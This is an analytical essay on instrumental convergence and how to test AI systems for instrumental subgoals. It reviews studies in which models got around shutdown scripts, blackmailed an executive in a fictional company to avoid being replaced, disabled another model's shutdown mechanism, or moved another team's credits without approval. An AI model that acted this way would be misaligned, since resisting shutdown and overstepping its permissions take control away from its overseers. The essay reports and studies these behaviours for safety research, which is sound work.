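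The bank example relies on values that most humans share, and an agent with randomly drawn goals might not have them. It might, for instance, dislike seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should think it as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so agents may still tend to seek power overall. He also points out that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

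That answers a demand for near certainty, but it doesn't establish the catastrophic claim. One agent's power need not come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken power from the rest. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Anyone who predicts that most agents would disempower humanity therefore has to argue that their goals conflict with ours, that the benefits to them of taking power outweigh the drawbacks and risks, and that they would need to take our power.

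### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's final goals, which Gallow considers the most plausible item. A machine whose goal next year is still to make paperclips will probably make more of them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to its goal. Bostrom regards keeping one's goals as more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself, since an exact copy could carry on with the same goal.

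He allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it, or delete a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is likely to be worth. Gallow adds the example of an agent that wants to press a certain button as often as possible, but each press changes what it wants, so it can act on its goal only by losing it.

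*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper that Rhyss wrote with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, goes further and denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. The paper distinguishes taking suitable means to one's ends from choosing those ends for good reasons. An agent that abandons a goal does not, by doing so, fail to take a means to any goal it has. For instance, someone who loses interest in chess and stops practising makes no mistake about how to win at chess.

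In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter suspected that the dispute was only about the word "goal". On this view, the agents we should fear want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Such a person would refuse a drug that would make him a murderer, because he cares now about the people he would kill later.

Writing down what the agent maximizes makes the disagreement clearer. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t. One agent scores every future state by its present utility function and maximizes the expected value of Σ U_now(s_t). Another scores each state by whatever utility function it will have at time t and maximizes the expected value of Σ U_t(s_t).

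Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10 if it accepts a change. If it judges the change by its present utility function, it refuses. It still has its goal when it makes this choice, so the timing problem doesn't arise. If it judges the change by its future utility function, it may welcome the change, especially if the new goal is easy to satisfy.

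The timing problem is therefore a good objection to deriving goal preservation from means-end reasoning alone, because such reasoning doesn't determine which sum an agent maximizes. Such reasoning also allows for an agent whose goal lapses without any decision. But an agent that wants there to be paperclips regardless of what it wants later is under pressure to keep that goal.

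## Judging whether an actual AI system is under instrumental pressure

We can stipulate the utility function and causal model of an imaginary paperclip maximizer, but a trained neural network comes with neither. Its developers can read every number in it, but none are labeled as goals or beliefs, and training may not have produced any. Anyone who claims that such a system is under instrumental pressure has to infer a goal and beliefs from its behavior, or else explain what "pressure" means for a system without them.

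### Systems that act as if they had forecast the result

Natural selection is a pseudoconsequentialist system. It has no model of the world and doesn't predict that webs will catch prey. Spiders weave webs because earlier spiders that wove them left more offspring. Still, according to Arbital, it is a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey.

The approximation fails when the environment changes. Natural selection did not immediately respond when humans started using birth control, and human genes still reflect what led to children in the ancestral environment. A planner whose goal was to have children would have changed its plans once it learned what contraceptives do.

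The program that learned to play Pong by repeating moves that had won before may be just as slow to adapt. Suppose that moving the paddle early wins 60 percent of rallies in training and moving it late wins 50 percent. Training then favours the early move by 10 percentage points. This gain plays the same role as expected utility does for a planner, but it is an average over past games rather than a forecast. If someone changes the ball so that the early move wins only 40 percent of rallies, a planner that knew of the change would switch at once, but the trained program may keep moving early until further training corrects it.

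"Pressure" on a pseudoconsequentialist system most naturally means the gain that a behaviour brought during training. This gain predicts what the system will do only where conditions resemble those of training. If a program earns reward for finishing tasks, and stopping early prevents it from finishing them, training could favour habits that keep the program running even if it never reasons about being switched off.

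The training method alone does not show whether the resulting system plans. Natural selection eventually produced humans, who make plans, without any planning of its own. Arbital suggests that optimizing a machine hard enough might likewise produce planning inside it, and that an AI that imitates a human planner must also represent planning somewhere.

### A guarantee test that uses only behaviour

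Applying the guarantee test to an agent's own beliefs requires knowing the expected utilities of its options. Ward and colleagues also give a version for observers who don't know them. The observer makes sure the suspected subgoal is already met, then watches whether the system acts differently. For example, if a shopper who was going to the store stays home because a neighbour has left milk on the doorstep, getting milk was a reason for the trip.

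Formally, the system is a *policy oracle* Γ, a function that takes a version of the environment and returns the policy the system follows in it. Let M be the actual environment and π = Γ(M) the system's policy there. In the altered environment M_{Y_π|W}, the variables Y take the values they would have had under π, in the settings W, whatever the system does. The system behaviourally intends those outcomes if

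Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W})

and no smaller Y or W produces a change. The formula contains no utility function, so the observer does not need to know the goal.

Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the one over beliefs under two assumptions. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximizes expected utility in every altered version of the environment. It must also keep its original policy only if that policy does strictly better than the alternative. The second assumption is needed because of ties. In the shopping model, driving and staying home are worth the same once the milk is certain to arrive, so a shopper who drove anyway would seem not to have been after milk. In practice, the cost of fuel would usually break the tie.

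No trained system is robustly optimal, but Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 came close enough for the test to be useful, because it adapted fairly well to a wide range of tasks. They acknowledge that the definition may ascribe intent to any system that adapts. A thermostat, for example, passes the test for "warm room" because it leaves the heating off when the sun has already warmed the room, even though it doesn't forecast anything. A positive result therefore shows that the system's behaviour depends on the outcome, but not that the system plans.

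### The test on a game player and on GPT-4

CoinRun is a video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles to collect a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end, so a program that runs there might be aiming for the coin or for the end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of a program trained on the normal levels, the program still ran to the end. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the program with the varied training intended to get the coin. However, the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the first program's behaviour. Ruling out the coin completely would require testing every combination of outcomes that includes it, which is not feasible.

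GPT-4 was tested by changing the prompt. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because the answer changed once help was coming, getting the user to seek help was, by this test, a reason for the original answer.

In another conversation, GPT-4 was prompted to make the user say "banana" and told that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and when the user said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". GPT-4 followed a two-step plan, but it did not find the subgoal of getting the user to say "monkey" unaided, because the prompt had supplied the link between the two words.

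Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognize his uncle. Or it may have understood from the start, and the added sentence shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Under either interpretation, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. Such side effects are a risk whenever an experimenter intervenes by adding words to a prompt.

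### Telling a subgoal from its rivals

The guarantee test does not show whether an agent pursues a subgoal as a means or as an end. A shopper who drives to the store for milk stops driving on arrival, but so does one who simply likes being there. An experimenter can distinguish them by leaving the subgoal unmet and making it useless for the final goal. If the store has sold out of milk, only the shopper who likes being there still drives to it.

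Suspicious behaviour in a language model has further possible explanations, because the model learns first from human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and then from training that rewards finished tasks. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | The subgoal is already met | The subgoal no longer helps | Clear instructions forbid the behaviour |
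|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental pressure | Stops | Stops | Stops if obeying outweighs the gain |
| Terminal goal | Stops, unless more is always better | Continues | Stops if obeying outweighs the goal |
| Trained habit | Continues if the situation looks familiar | Continues if the situation looks familiar | Depends on the training |
| Imitation of training text | Depends on how similar stories go | Depends on how similar stories go | Depends on how similar stories go |
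| Ambiguous instructions | Depends on how the system reads them | Depends on how the system reads them | Stops |

The usefulness column most clearly distinguishes instrumental pressure from a terminal goal. It distinguishes instrumental pressure from habit less clearly, because training on varied tasks can produce a habit that changes with how useful the behavior is. Such a habit differs from a plan only in situations unlike those in training.

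### Whether models drop a subgoal that has stopped helping

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would still pursue a subgoal that was no longer useful. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, move through mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs.

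Most of the key-fetching therefore depended on the key's usefulness, as instrumental pressure predicts, but some did not. When the maze had no door, 75 percent of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, compared with about 50 percent expected from choosing a route at random. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. An action can thus have both an instrumental reason and a learned association behind it, and the experiment gives a rough idea of how much each contributes.

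A maze takes only a few moves, but *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a model has pursued a subgoal for a long time. The models managed a simulated investment fund whose goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The prompt told them to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, until the fund met a set target. They were then supposed to return to cutting emissions and sell the high-emission shares.

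The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no profit phase. If a model put 80 percent of its budget into low-emission companies without the profit phase and 60 percent after it, its drift through action was 0.2. Drift through inaction was the extra share of high-emission stock still in the portfolio at the end.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but to very different extents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and even after 64 rounds of seeking profit it was only slightly slow to sell in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Failing to sell the old shares was generally a larger problem than drift through action.

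The models that drifted may have come to treat profit as an end rather than a means, a change that some researchers call *intrinsification*. Arike and colleagues found some evidence that the models were instead continuing the pattern of their own earlier replies. When they replaced the models' replies from the profit phase with random strings and left the users' messages in place, the models still drifted, and did so more often after more random replies. A terminal goal of writing random strings is implausible, so pattern continuation probably explains this drift. Filling the same space with one repeated token caused much less drift, which suggests that length alone was not the cause.

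Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. When they asked the models to state their goals at the end, those that drifted most were the most likely to name profit. This is consistent with intrinsification, but a model that was only continuing a pattern would give the same answer. The four models are also now old, and the researchers advised against using the test to compare later models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored almost perfectly.

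### Looking for subgoals inside the network

Behaviour can also mislead when a system has false beliefs, because a move that is sensible given those beliefs looks like a failure to pursue the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a *probe*, a small separate network that reads a model's internal activity, to recover the map of a maze that GPT-OSS-20B seemed to be using. The probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the recovered map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about where things were.

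*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that subgoals are readable in a similar way. When a language model writes a sorting program, one step may be to divide a list into two halves. The researchers could detect that step in the model's internal activity several tokens before the model wrote any code for it. The same encoding could trigger the step in another programming language, so it represented more than the next words.

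This is some evidence that language models hold subgoals as separate internal items. It does not show that a model holds a subgoal because of what the subgoal leads to. To test this, an experimenter would have to make the subgoal useless and see whether its encoding disappears. Reading a model's internal activity is also easier than using it to control the model. Arghal and colleagues could not change their model's moves by altering the activity in a single layer; they had to alter all the layers together.

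### Experiments on shutdown

The best-known evidence on survival comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A prompt telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

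Staying on was useful for the maths, so these results are compatible with instrumental pressure, but also with a terminal goal of survival or confusion about which instruction mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. Their team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

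| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| The prompt does not mention shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt tells the model to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The prompt gives shutdown precedence and explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original prompt, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

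OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit answers early or save work. Gemini's 7 percent compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive does. In the version that told Gemini to allow shutdown, 89 percent of the non-compliant runs included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. They compare Gemini to a player in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game and suspects that this is part of a puzzle. They don't claim that their clarified prompt would work everywhere, and the prompts Palisade wrote to clarify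 the instructions were less effective in Palisade's own test.

The version with the late shutdown is the most informative. Once Gemini had submitted its answers, staying on could no longer help with the maths, and it complied every time. A strong terminal goal of survival would still have given it a reason to stay on, but an instrumental reason would have disappeared. The result therefore supports the instrumental explanation as much as the one about ambiguity. The two are compatible because the instructions affect how much weight a model gives to finishing the maths, and any weight above zero gives it a reason to avoid shutdown until the maths is done.

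A commenter on the post suggested that the models may have recognized that avoiding shutdown would help, but cared more about following explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that this was only "narrow" instrumental convergence, a response to one assigned task rather than a general tendency toward self-preservation. The commenter thought a model that worked out the usefulness of survival afresh for each new task would be just as worrying. The narrow case meets the definition of instrumental pressure, but further evidence is needed to show that the same pressure arises for most tasks.

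They also disagreed about remedies. The researcher thought the worst cases would be tractable if people could state constraints in plain language and have models obey them. The commenter expected that nobody could write an instruction for every harmful subgoal, which is the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

Complete compliance also doesn't show whether the clear instruction outweighed the gain from staying on or removed that gain. An experimenter could find out by giving the model a permitted way to submit the remaining answers before it shuts down. The model would use this option if it still had the goal of completing the maths problems, and would otherwise have no reason to.

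Some experiments are harder to explain by a conflict with an assigned task. Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to prevent their own replacement. In a passage quoted by another commenter on the post, Anthropic reports that most models still did so when they had no explicit goal and the replacement had exactly the same goals. This comes close to a guarantee test. A model that wanted to survive only to serve the company should have had no reason to prevent its replacement by a successor that served it equally well. But some models doubted that the successor shared their goals, so they had no guarantee that it would serve the company equally well. Others said self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for survival, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

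Models have also protected each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model, with which it had a history of good relations, in 99.7 percent of trials. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts did not stress the importance of their goals. But Dawn Song, one of the researchers on the peer experiments, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. The rescue did not obviously serve any assigned task. It could be explained by imitation of human stories about loyalty or by a terminal preference for the other model's survival, and a high rate in one scenario is not enough to distinguish between them.

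### Varying how useful a shortcut is

In 2016, Arbital judged that machine learning was still well short of the abilities that would naturally lead to convergent instrumental strategies. For instance, a system won't see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and can achieve more with more resources. Ten years later, researchers can test ordinary commercial models for these strategies, though their tests don't all measure the same thing.

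*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) has a language model score each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence. In one scenario, an AI organizing a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The AI might propose keeping them out as a means to its goal, because it is imitating how activists behave in its training text, or because that is its honest reading of its instruction to ensure "maximum positive impact". A score for that one response could not show which reason applied. Comparing the response with one from a matched scenario, in which the sceptics posed no threat to the conference, would help.

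*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests AI agents in matched scenarios. An agent with a routine computing job, such as keeping a cloud service running on a short budget, can follow the official procedure or take a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team without approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to disable a control that would shut down the machine. The researchers ran ten models three times on each of seven tasks in eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They identified shortcuts mainly from the final state of the files and services, not from the models' explanations.

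The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

One comparison varied only whether a shortcut helped to finish the task; the rules permitted it in both versions. Models took the shortcut in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it didn't, a fall of 7.6 percentage points. We would not expect so large a fall if models valued the shortcut as a terminal goal or took it out of unconditional habit. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether models break rules for instrumental reasons, because taking the shortcut broke no rule.

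In the versions that forbade the shortcut, blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 to 37. The replanning difference explains why blocking it had such a large effect. Models finished the task in almost 99 percent of runs when the official procedure worked, so the shortcut had almost nothing to add, but it was the only way to finish once the procedure was blocked.

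The same reasoning explains why telling models that success was critical did not change the rate at all. The official procedure was open in that version, so models had almost nothing to gain from another route, even with higher stakes. The result therefore doesn't count against instrumental pressure. A fair test would raise the stakes while the procedure was blocked.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the 86 cases individually and judged that 83 were shortcuts aimed at the task. In 74 of the 83, the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 78 it linked the shortcut to the task in its own words. This makes an accident or a misreading unlikely in most cases, but a trained habit of trying things until the task is done would look the same. The behaviour was not hard to change. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the shortcut appeared in 13 of 18 runs with the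 official procedure blocked, and in 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy.

The models that took no shortcuts are harder to interpret. When the official procedure for the cloud budget failed, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GPT-5.5 may have had no goal that the credits would serve, or it may have had such a goal but given more weight to the rules. It might also have suspected a test, in which case its good behaviour could have been instrumental. The researchers found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, and the model took no shortcut in 10 of those. However, they could not count unexpressed suspicions.
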